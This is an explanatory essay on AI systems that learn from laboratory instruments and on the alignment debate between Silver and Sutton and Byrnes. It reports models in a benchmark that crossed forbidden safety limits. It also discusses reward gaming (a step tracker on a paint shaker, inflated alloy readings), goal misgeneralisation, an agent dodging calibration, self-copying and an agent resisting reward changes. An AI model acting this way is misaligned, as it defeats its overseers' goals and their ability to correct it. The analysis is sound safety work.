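# AI systems that gather their own data from instruments: what this means for alignment

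## How AI systems learn from instruments instead of text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Readings from robots, spectrometers, satellites and laboratory equipment are a second, growing source of data. Instrument data means readings of this kind, as opposed to the text, labels and ratings that people produce. Some AI systems now choose which readings to take next. In a self-driving laboratory, for example, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, and the result guides the next choice.

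The shift from text to instruments matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Text contains a lot of information about what people want, because they use it to argue, give advice, complain and apologise. A furnace thermometer's readings contain no such information, although a person did decide where to put the thermometer. How large the difference is depends on how readings enter a system and who makes which decisions along the way.

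### What people put into a text-trained model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model receives an enormous body of text, usually from web crawls, books and articles, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes. The training procedure then adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The text is written by people, most of whom don't know it is used for training.

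People also decide what to leave out. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) notes that the standard collections, including C4, the Pile and FineWeb, are all curated, filtered and deduplicated. There are too many pages for people to read, so they write rules that programs apply. The choice of rules has a measurable effect. *FLUX* (2026), which presents one such filtering pipeline, compares small models trained on 60 billion tokens each. The model trained on data filtered by FLUX scored 32.14% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the one trained on data filtered by FineWeb's pipeline scored 29.88%. The gap is small, on a test where guessing scores 25%, but it comes from differences in what the programs kept and discarded. Human curation therefore means the selecting, filtering, labelling and checking of training data by people or by rules they wrote.

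Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model's behaviour and skills. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual sequence, which begins with example answers for the model to imitate. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Liquid AI, describes filtering at this stage too, which removed a substantial part of the examples gathered, and far more from some open-source sets than from the proprietary ones. Next, people rank several answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. In reinforcement learning, the system then produces actions, here answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into a score, and in this case it is the reward model's prediction of what a person would have preferred.

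Some of the later training of text models already runs without people judging the answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, uses an off-the-shelf reward model to score every answer. That stage of training takes only the questions and answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, and ignores the verdicts. Human preferences still influence the scores indirectly, through whatever went into the reward model. Where an answer can be checked, as in arithmetic, a program can score it without any model of human preferences, and the LFM2 report describes a set of tasks with rewards of that sort. So the fair comparison for instrument data is with a text-trained model whose later training is already partly automatic.

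### One turn of a self-driving laboratory

*Toward Self-Driving Laboratory 2.0* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving laboratory into three parts: automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and software that coordinates the two and manages the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the cycle these laboratories run, which is older than the name "self-driving laboratory", to two robots of the 2000s and 2010s, Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve, which screened compounds for drugs. In King's account, the system represents what it knows, selects an experiment, translates the experiment into instructions for the machines, runs them, collects and analyses the data, updates its model and starts again.

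An invented example shows what each step involves. A laboratory bakes a powder in a furnace to turn as much of it as possible into one particular crystal. The software starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of three hypotheses: that the best temperature is 700, 800 or 900 °C. Under all three, the best temperature converts 80% of the powder, a temperature 100 °C away from it converts 50%, and one 200 °C away converts 20%.

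The software then chooses a temperature for the next run. Averaged over the hypotheses, the expected yield is 60% at 800 °C and 50% at either 700 °C or 900 °C, so a program that only maximized the next batch's yield would pick 800 °C. But if that run yielded 50%, the result wouldn't show whether the best temperature was 700 °C or 900 °C, since both hypotheses predict that figure. At 900 °C the three hypotheses predict different yields (20%, 50% and 80%), so the result will better distinguish between them. The software gives up some expected yield and picks 900 °C.

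A robot arm loads a crucible and a furnace heats it. An X-ray diffractometer then scans the product and records a pattern of peaks. A separate program compares the peaks with a library of known crystals and estimates that 60% of the powder has converted.

The update is Bayes' rule. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes it out for self-driving laboratories; for a short list of hypotheses it comes to

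new(h) = P(y | do(a), h) × old(h) ÷ Σₖ ( P(y | do(a), k) × old(k) )

where h is a hypothesis, a the experiment, y the result, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses k. The "do" marks that the system set the temperature itself and did not merely come across a furnace that happened to stand at 900. Suppose readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 15 points. A result of 60% is then ordinary if 800 °C is best, a stretch if 900 is, and very unlikely if 700 is. The probabilities move from a third each to 2% for 700, 65% for 800 and 33% for 900. The next run goes to 800 °C, with an expected yield of 69%.

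This cycle is a closed loop when it repeats without a human decision each time. In place of the three hypotheses, real laboratories use a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts an outcome, with an uncertainty, for every possible setting. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a surrogate model. An acquisition function then scores the settings, balancing the promise of a good result against the chance to learn something. Reinforcement learning fits better in principle when an experiment is a chain of steps (heat, hold, grind, heat again) with one result at the end. But it needs more trials than a physical laboratory can usually run, and Chen and colleagues expect it to rely on simulators and old records.

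The example assumed that the thermometer was accurate. If it reads 40 degrees high, the run recorded at 900 degrees and every repeat of it took place at 860. An error like this, which pushes every reading the same way and does not shrink with repetition, is called a systematic error. The usual remedy is calibration, which means comparing an instrument with a known standard to correct its readings. Without calibration, the loop would still find a good temperature setting for that furnace, but the same recipe would work less well in another one.

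### Three ways for readings to enter training

Most commonly, as in the loop above, the system trains only a small model that maps settings to outcomes for one problem. The model does not use language, and people supply nearly everything else. In *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, researchers designed 252 candidate light-emitting molecules and used calculations to cut the list to 51. The laboratory then made and tested those 51, at about 15 a day.

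Less visibly, people also choose what data the small model receives. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Argonne National Laboratory for solvents in which a charged battery molecule would last. The most trustworthy method detects the molecule directly through its unpaired electron, but testing 15 combinations took four months of instrument time. Nuclear magnetic resonance was faster, but its overlapping signals needed too much human interpretation. Gas chromatography let air into the samples. The group chose to measure how the colour of the solution fades, accepting less chemical information so that they could test 768 samples a week. As a result, all the data that later reached the learning software were colour readings.

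A language model can also run the loop. The best documented case is a joint project between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots in Boston mixed and tested them, and GPT-5 received a file of the protein yields before designing the next round. Over six rounds, the partners tested 29,527 mixtures. The best cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, as Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. A model can use results this way without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training, because the results arrive in the prompt. The weights still come from training on text and ratings.

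People made many of the decisions in that project. They chose the protein, the target (cost per gram), the plate layout, the number of repeats, the controls and the permitted reagents, and they included purified protein on each plate as a calibration standard. When repeats in the first round varied by more than 40%, staff reformulated several of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the recipe to beat. Results then improved sharply, but it is impossible to tell from the published sequence of rounds how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from the staff. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that when GPT-5 was offered new reagents, it included so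 many that the recipe called for a negative amount of water, and Ginkgo's technicians ran it anyway at a slightly larger volume.

The second way is to use laboratory results in post-training. A language model proposes a recipe, the laboratory makes it, and a reward function turns the measurement into a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to propose recipes like those that scored well. The measured outcome replaces the reward model. In *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit*, Lila says of its platform, "Every hypothesis gets graded by reality, then the model tries again." Lila is describing its own product and gives no figures. Periodic Labs, another start-up, has a similar plan. A model of this type still begins with pretraining on human text, and training on laboratory results then modifies what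 it learned there.

In the third way, a model would learn only from instrument readings from the start of training. The nearest examples are weather models trained directly on observations, but they do a narrow job. Robots are a weaker example because they also learn from people. *Physical AI* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers both human demonstrations and data that machines collect themselves in its data chapter. For general-purpose systems, the third way is still mostly a thought experiment, but it matters because some of the strongest claims about instrument data are about a system that has never seen human text.

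Each of the three leaves people with decisions to make.

| What people decide | Small model that picks experiments | Language model post-trained on results | Model trained on readings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The quantity to improve and the range of settings to search | The tasks, plus everything the earlier text and ratings instilled | What the model has to predict |
| Instruments | The few devices in one laboratory | The laboratories that the model can reach | Which sensors exist, where they stand and what they can detect |
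| Calibration | Standards and controls run beside the samples | The same, and agreement between laboratories | Corrections to the archive, often from before training began |
| Analysis software | The program that turns a signal into a number | The same program, which now also feeds the reward | The processing between raw signal and stored record |
| Reward | The acquisition function and the weights on cost and risk | The reward function | The measure of prediction error, and a reward function if the system also acts |

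"Bypassing human curation" is therefore a matter of degree. With web text, a rule that somebody wrote keeps or drops each document. In a closed loop, nobody needs to look at individual readings, but people still choose what to measure and what to optimize, such as colour rather than magnetism, or cost per gram rather than purity. Each choice affects thousands of readings. These choices are fewer and easier to write down than the habits of millions of writers, but they contain much less information about people. For example, choosing a plate reader reflects a view about throughput but hardly any view about how to treat others.

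### How far the loop runs without people in 2026

Autonomy levels are a poor guide because different scales can rate the same laboratory differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step scale and places only a few platforms at the fourth step, "high autonomy", including A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts A-Lab at level 5, full autonomy. King's scale runs from 0 to 5 and reserves level 5 for systems that find important problems on their own. On this scale, a laboratory where people choose the question and the possible actions would be at level 3. King says the instruments, materials, objectives and permitted actions of present systems are "largely predetermined".

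How often a person has to intervene is more informative. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, logged every message in a campaign at the University of Toronto, where an AI agent ran a chemical analyser over 28 small reactions. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and interpreted 16 results. The researcher had already approved the goal, the method and the budget. About 20 minutes after that approval, the researcher had also ordered the agent to measure every sample and raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30. Working unattended for that long is still an achievement, and Liu and colleagues present it as an advance on ordinary practice, in which the step from analysing results to designing the next experiment "today needs a human in every iteration".

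Much of the remaining human intervention is physical. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that a jammed rack, a spill or an empty reagent jar at A-Lab halts the night's work and alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix it. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that such disruptions "frequently interrupt workflows". Many robot arms follow hard-coded motions that work only if every vial is exactly where the program expects it, so the group built a remote control that lets an operator steer the arm and pick up a dropped vial. People notice when work halts, but *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups, after which the system still reports a result with no sign that anything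 went wrong.

Robertson and colleagues had to source about 150 chemicals for their partly automated experiments and prepare them by hand, on what they call a "punishing weekly schedule", and purchasing ended up limiting their speed. Their learning software found good solvents only two to three times faster than a well-designed random trial would have, and the advantage shrank as the untested chemicals ran out. Their experience comes from one laboratory with an awkward problem, but it suggests that partial automation can create manual labour as well as remove it.

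Language models have let laboratories attempt more, but so far they have not removed these limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that the published demonstrations close parts of the loop within a bounded apparatus and "do not establish an unattended general scientist". The survey also reports that skill at answering questions about a field did not reliably lead to competence at the bench.

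Existing laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for, and a new experiment takes extensive engineering by hand, but these limits are easing. Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, presents a system that takes a high-level goal and works out the layout, robot skills and workflow by itself. The test was a real synthesis of quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). Automated laboratories are also growing. Ginkgo has sold remote runs in its automated laboratory since March, from $39 each, and is building a 97-robot laboratory for the US Department of Energy, due to open by 2030. However, *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* calls full autonomy an unacceptable risk for national facilities that many research teams share, where failures are costly and every user's experiment is different.

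If the share of training that comes from such loops keeps growing, AI systems could differ from text-trained ones in three ways. The first is the amount of value signals in their training. Value signals are anything that shows a model what people want or think right, whether text, examples or ratings. Does a system that learns more from instruments end up with less of this, and does it matter if the text came first? The second is data provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, how it was produced and what was done to it. A person can read a suspicious web page, but who can check a million readings that a machine requested, took and processed itself? The third is error correction. Experiments can refute a false belief that a model would have learned from text, but a faulty thermometer can introduce a new error into every reading, so it is unclear which mistakes a closed loop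 would remove and which it would keep.

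## The view that the physical world corrects errors and goals

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, makes the best-known case for training AI systems on the results of their own actions. Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They expect measured results to correct the false beliefs that a system inherits from people and, with a little human feedback, badly chosen goals as well. They use "experience" to mean any data that a system produces by acting and observing what happens. It can come from a furnace and an X-ray diffractometer, or from a program that checks mathematical proofs.

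### Judging an action by its result

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually score them without seeing what would happen if somebody acted on them, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Suppose a chemist scores recipes that an AI system proposes, expecting a yield of 70% from a familiar recipe and 40% from an odd one that would actually yield 90%. Training on the chemist's scores steers the system away from the better recipe, and more training makes it avoid that recipe more reliably. If the score is the measured yield, one trial of the odd recipe is enough to expose the mistake, although something must still lead the system to try it. This kind of score is a grounded reward, which is computed from measured consequences in the world rather than from a person's judgement of the action beforehand.

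Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That is probably too strong, because people can often recognize a good answer they could not have produced. The claim does hold where even an expert can't tell a good proposal from a bad one by looking at it, which is common in research.

Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about text. A system trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without that contact with the world, they write, an AI system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

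Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every attempt by either system could be checked exactly for almost no money. Laboratory measurements are noisy and expensive, and somebody has to define the goal they are used to track. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not extend from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They think it can now, because newer agents can operate computers and other equipment, and newer training methods work on open-ended reasoning.

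A grounded reward can still come from a person. People measure a consequence when they report whether a cake they ate was tasty or how much a headache hurts. Silver and Sutton want people to judge results they have experienced, whereas today's raters judge proposals. Their plan therefore includes signals about what people value, but far fewer than a library of human text contains.

### Steering an agent with two levels of optimization

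Maximizing a single measurement would make a poor general-purpose assistant, as Silver and Sutton accept. Their answer is to let the user's feedback adjust the reward, in what they call bi-level optimization. They present it as a sketch of one possible approach and describe it in words. In simple notation, let s₁ to sₙ be the measured signals, such as heart rate or yield, and let w₁ to wₙ be adjustable weights. The reward is then

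r(s; w) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that could combine the signals in more complicated ways, but a weighted sum is enough to show the idea. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy π (its rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward over time:

π*(w) = the π that maximizes E[ Σₜ r(sₜ; w) ]

Here E means the expected value, and the sum runs over moments t. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead to the best user feedback U, given how the agent behaves under those weights:

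w* = the w that maximizes E[ U(π*(w)) ]

In their fitness example, a user asks to get fitter, and the reward combines resting heart rate, sleep and steps. With invented numbers, the reward could be the day's steps in thousands, plus w₂ times the hours of sleep, minus half a point for each beat per minute of resting heart rate above 60. At first w₂ is 1. The agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward when w₂ = 1 | Reward when w₂ = 4 |
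|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-evening runs | 14,000 | 6 | 62 | 19 | 37 |
| Morning walks | 10,000 | 7.5 | 64 | 15.5 | 38 |

With the first weights, the agent recommends late-evening runs. After a week the user is exhausted and rates the plan 3 out of 10. The upper level raises the weight on sleep to 4, which makes the morning walks score higher, and a week later the user rates them 8. The user supplied two ratings in that time, while a watch supplied thousands of readings. This illustrates Silver and Sutton's claim that a small amount of human data can support a large amount of autonomous learning.

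But the system can't tell from a rating of 3 that sleep was the problem. It has to work that out from something else, such as the user's comments, or try several sets of weights and compare the ratings. Each attempt takes the user another week.

A laboratory might use the same plan to look for a strong alloy. The first reward gives one point for every 100 megapascals of tensile strength. Recipe A reaches 900 megapascals and scores 9, and recipe B reaches 700 and scores 7, so the agent pursues A. Engineers then reject A because it cracks when they bend it. The testing machine had also recorded how far each sample stretched before it broke: 2% for A and 12% for B. The upper level adds half a point to the reward for each per cent of stretch. A now scores 10 and B scores 13, so the agent switches to B.

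Suppose that machining recipe B releases a toxic dust that no instrument in the laboratory detects. No choice of weights on strength and stretch can penalize the dust, so somebody has to notice the problem and add a new signal. The time before a problem appears also varies. A bending test exposes brittleness in an afternoon, but corrosion might take years to show. The upper level can therefore correct a reward only if the harm reaches a person who gives feedback and the system measures something related to it. The main objection to the plan is that a capable agent might also learn to influence the feedback.

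Most self-driving laboratories in 2026 have only the lower level, so staff change the objective by hand if it turns out to be wrong.

### Adapting to change and correcting a bad reward

Silver and Sutton claim several safety benefits for agents that keep learning, including the ability to adapt. A fixed system can become unsuited to a world that has changed, whereas a learning agent could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic. It could also notice that its behaviour was causing people concern or distress, and change that behaviour.

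AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam), a benchmark from November 2026, bears on the part about hardware. It gives models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini control of real automated laboratories. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes its first round in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). In one test, a pipetting machine's output gradually drifted from the volume the model had requested. The models adjusted their later instructions to compensate, much as Silver and Sutton predict, but they showed little ability to recognize that the machine was faulty and ask for calibration. Compensating can rescue one experiment, but the machine will still be faulty in the next.

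The models did worse on safety. In a colour-matching task, the testers told them in advance that some ranges of colour were forbidden. Almost without exception, the models entered a forbidden range to get closer to the target. None of them met the full set of safety requirements. GPT 5.5 had the highest overall score, 41 out of 100, among the models that completed the whole laboratory evaluation. These models were trained on text and receive results in their prompts, whereas Silver and Sutton have in mind agents that learn continually over months or years. Further training might teach such an agent to respect the limits, but only if crossing a limit reduces its reward. A reward based only on how close a mixture comes to the target colour includes no such penalty.

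The second claimed benefit is that people can correct a bad reward step by step. Silver and Sutton discuss a thought experiment in which an AI system whose goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. In their version, people show concern while the system is still making a moderate number of paperclips, and the reward changes in response. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole. They add that, as with human goal-setting, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

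This view reasonably describes how to fix errors that are visible, gradual and reversible. Such an error might give a user a week of poor sleep or an engineer a batch of brittle alloy. This kind of correction protects much less against a harm that arrives all at once, or against an agent that resists having its reward changed.

Silver and Sutton also admit two safety drawbacks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to step in, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make AI systems harder to interpret. Both weaken the case for step-by-step correction. The upper level depends on people noticing problems and responding, and an agent that runs for months on its own will receive less of that feedback. If people also can't follow its reasoning, they can judge it only by the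 consequences they happen to see.

### How much physical trials slow AI down

The last benefit Silver and Sutton claim is that dependence on physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement, because physical actions take time. For example, nobody can finish the trials of a new drug overnight.

Protein design is a good test of this view because AI made the design step extremely fast in 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how an internal research model designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. People gave the model one prompt and four follow-ups. It generated 318,484 designs in 64 hours and selected 180 for testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026). Researchers added 31 more with its help. Two outside laboratories,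 Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested the 211 proteins, and 17 met the criteria for binding.

Fewer than one design in a thousand reached a laboratory bench, but that ratio overstates how much laboratory testing held the work back, because the software was meant to discard poor candidates cheaply. InternetUA's *Шанс на порятунок* (2026) reports that it screened 553,052 pairings of protein and toxin. Cost also limited the number of tests. EconoTimes put the laboratory bill near $150,000, or about $700 per protein if it covers all 211. At that price, testing every design would cost more than $220 million.

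The elapsed time is a better guide. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026), by the investment research firm that helped develop the prompts, reports that the team set the model to work on 11 August. Anthropic published the results ten weeks later, on 20 October. Those weeks include analysis and writing as well as laboratory work, but the 64 hours of design were still a small part of the total. Citrini concludes that AI in biology will move in a way that is "both alarmingly fast and not fast enough".

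The same results support the argument that measurement corrects mistakes. The 211 tested proteins had looked promising on a computer, but 194 failed to qualify in laboratory tests. InternetUA reports that 11 of the 60 proteins the model designed for a single toxin succeeded. The model also designed proteins to bind several toxins at once, but none qualified against more than one.

Laboratories can test many designs in parallel. An earlier campaign, which Anthropic published in August, covered 15 targets, with 24 or 48 hours for each design session. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the laboratories obtained reliable measurements for 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* gives the company's share of the work as 1,260 proteins in less than three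 weeks, or more than 60 a day.

But parallel testing doesn't shorten the wait for a result, and a system that learns from each round needs the results before it can plan the next one. If design takes 64 hours and testing takes three weeks, the system can complete 15 rounds a year. Instant design would raise that to 17. Ten times as many laboratories could test ten times as many proteins in each round, or pursue ten projects at once, but each project would still get about 15 rounds a year.

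The wait depends heavily on the experiment. The first round of AISLE ran 4,079 experiments in 46,626 minutes across two sites, by 机器之心's figures, or about 11 minutes each. The tasks were simple, such as matching a colour or estimating how acidic a compound is. A loop that waits 11 minutes for each result could run more than a hundred rounds a day. At the other extreme, the scorpion proteins have only passed a test of binding to lab-made toxins. Anthropic proposes to check next whether they bind toxins from real venom, then whether they work in cells, and then whether they protect mice. Each of these stages will probably take longer than the binding test, and any human trials would take longer still.

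Simulation can also speed up a project by reducing the number of physical trials it needs. Anthropic writes that about 10 to 15% of designs bind in a typical protein campaign, and that its best set-up reached 35%. A team that wants ten binders would need about 80 tests at the typical rate and about 29 at the higher one. Each AISLE site also has a digital twin, a simulation of its equipment in which a model can try many experiments before it runs a real one. Real results are then used to correct the simulation. Simulation saves time only to the extent that it is accurate, and the failure of 194 promising proteins suggests that its accuracy is limited for a hard problem in biology.

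The bigger weakness in the argument is that Silver and Sutton treat slow physical trials as a brake on AI self-improvement, but most of the work of improving AI happens on computers. Researchers write code, train models and test them without physical experiments. Anthropic notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where answers can be checked fairly quickly, such as mathematics. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's leading examples of learning from experience, produced its 100 million proofs entirely in software. Physical trials will probably slow the arrival of new drugs and materials for some time, but they are weak protection against rapid improvement in AI itself.

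### Who acts on this view in 2026

Periodic Labs is the clearest example of a company that uses physical instruments. Its founders are Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google Brain and DeepMind. In TechCrunch's *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*, Fedus described the plan to train models on laboratory results as "making contact with reality". The founders also value failed experiments because models can learn from them, even though scientific journals seldom reward them. Their argument concerns data and scientific incentives, not safety.

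Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes much further from human data, but it plans to use simulations rather than physical instruments. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by the company's investors Huang and Lin, describes a planned "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Using simulations gives up two advantages that Silver and Sutton claimed for the physical world. Simulated trials don't have to wait for a drug to work or a metal to corrode, so the natural brake disappears, and a simulation can't correct mistakes that its builders put into it.

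Silver also argues for simulation on safety grounds, because it lets researchers watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones, before the agent acts in the real world. "We can actually see what kind of behavior emerges from this," he says in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. Watching an agent in a simulation is safer than watching it in a hospital, and could expose cruelty or indifference early. But it wouldn't show researchers how to replace those traits with something better, and an agent that behaves well among simulated beings may behave differently among people.

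Sutton's venture, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK, a design he presented in 2025 for an agent that keeps learning from experience as it operates. OaK concerns how an agent learns, not where its experience comes from, so it could work with a simulator as well as a laboratory.

Discovery Loop, which four leading Google researchers founded in August 2026, wants to "automate the experimental loop" in many fields. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, used the phrase in pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company*. His list of target fields starts with machine learning, where an experiment is a program and needs no physical instruments. Google's promised support also suits this kind of experiment. It consists of a stake in the company and a year of cloud computing, according to Small (2026), in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own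 AI Company*. Small describes the goal as running experiments from idea to result without a human in the loop. Discovery Loop's product is this autonomy, but Silver and Sutton count the loss of chances to intervene among the risks.

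## The view that measurements give a system no reason to care about people

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to align reinforcement-learning agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI systems will probably learn mainly from the results of their own actions. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to their paper, he argues that such a system would not care whether people live or die, and would behave well only while doing so benefited it. He thinks no combination of heart rates, yields and user ratings would change that. He adds that neither he nor anyone else has a solution.

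### What observation teaches

The argument begins with an old philosophical point that no one can work out what to want from facts alone. In Byrnes's example, a man called Ahmed queues and gets an ice cream a few minutes later. Anyone watching learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but that is a reason to join it only for someone who already wants ice cream. The same is true of facts about other people's minds. Hunters and soldiers think hard about what their targets believe and want, and then kill them. A system with a year of someone's heart-rate readings might learn exactly what frightens that person, but the readings would give it no reason to avoid frightening them.

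Most people find this strange because they rarely watch others so coldly. People have innate drives to fit in, be liked and feel for each other, which Byrnes counts as part of the brain's reward function. They feel some pull to try skateboarding when somebody they admire takes it up, and the opposite when it is somebody they despise. They see the same kind of fact in both cases, and their motive comes from their drives.

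Text-trained models, by contrast, get their conduct from learning to predict text. If a person in some document writes "sorry" after breaking a friend's cup, pretraining makes the model more likely to predict that word in that context. Because predicting a word and producing it are almost the same operation for a language model, the model also becomes more likely to write "sorry" itself, without any reward or any wish to imitate. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

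A brain or a robot has no such shortcut, because it predicts sounds and images but acts by sending commands to muscles or motors. A laboratory robot that watches a technician wipe up a spill can learn to predict a clean bench, but that prediction doesn't move its arm. The robot will wipe up spills only if doing so has led to reward. Robots that train on human demonstrations recover part of the shortcut when the recordings include the motor commands.

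An agent that learns almost entirely from measured rewards therefore has neither the drives people are born with nor the habits a language model learns from text. It may still cooperate most of the time, because cooperation is useful. Byrnes warns against concluding that an agent with good reasons to follow norms in 95% of situations will also follow them in the other 5%.

Byrnes makes the point more generally in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI system that founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes knows of only two explanations that work in practice. Either the system imitates skilled people, or it searches for whatever actions bring about a result, with no built-in preference for decent methods.

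### Two ways for a reward to go wrong

Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant earns reward for the steps a wearable tracker counts. Byrnes points out that the assistant could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. If the shaker registers three steps a second and the reward is one point per thousand steps, a day on the shaker earns 259 points, while a day of hard running might earn 14.

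DeepMind (2020) explains that the same ability finds both good ideas and tricks that exploit a flawed reward. AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised Go experts and was pivotal in its game against the champion Lee Sedol. A robot in another project was supposed to stack one block on another, but its reward depended on the height of the first block's underside, so it flipped that block over instead. Both systems found unexpected ways to earn reward, but only AlphaGo's reward matched what its designers wanted.

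A laboratory that rewards an agent for strong alloys could have the same trouble. Suppose its testing machine pulls each sample until it breaks, then divides the force by the cross-section listed on the agent's order form. An alloy sample with a true strength of 700 megapascals and a cross-section of 10 square millimetres breaks at 7,000 newtons. If the agent's milling instructions leave the sample at 12 square millimetres but the form still lists 10, it breaks at 8,400 newtons and the machine records 840 megapascals, even though its force gauge is accurate. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because trial and error can lead it to thicker samples just as it can lead it to better recipes.

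Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matches the reward in training and departs from it in new situations. It arises because an agent can't receive the reward for a plan before carrying it out. To compare plans, it uses a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. A common training rule corrects the estimate after each step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × ( r + γV(s′) − V(s) )

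Here s is the situation, r the reward that followed, s′ the next situation, α the learning rate, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from a furnace programme that earns 2, and no later rewards follow. At a learning rate of one half, its estimate falls to 6 after one run, 4 after two and 3 after three. In the comments under his essay, Byrnes accepts that continued learning usually corrects misgeneralised goals in this way.

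But the agent has to try something before the rule can correct its estimate. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would score the drug very highly, but the person has never taken it, and their choice depends on the value function, which rates addiction as bad. Some people with an addiction even take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and so edit their own reward function to fit what they already value. This is sensible for the person, but a programmer who wrote a reward function and expected an agent to follow it would see the same behaviour as a loss of control.

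In the alloy laboratory, technicians might stop all testing for a day whenever they calibrate the machine. During training the machine is new and hardly drifts, so calibration brings a day without reward and no visible benefit, and the agent's value function comes to rate it as bad. This does no harm while the technicians set the schedule. If the agent later controls the schedule, it may keep postponing calibration even after the machine has begun to read low and calibration would raise its scores, and so never collect the experience that would correct its estimate. Byrnes names such avoidance as one of two cases in which misgeneralised goals persist. The other is an irreversible act, such as an agent copying itself to another computer, because correction then comes too late.

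### Why repair could work for years and then fail

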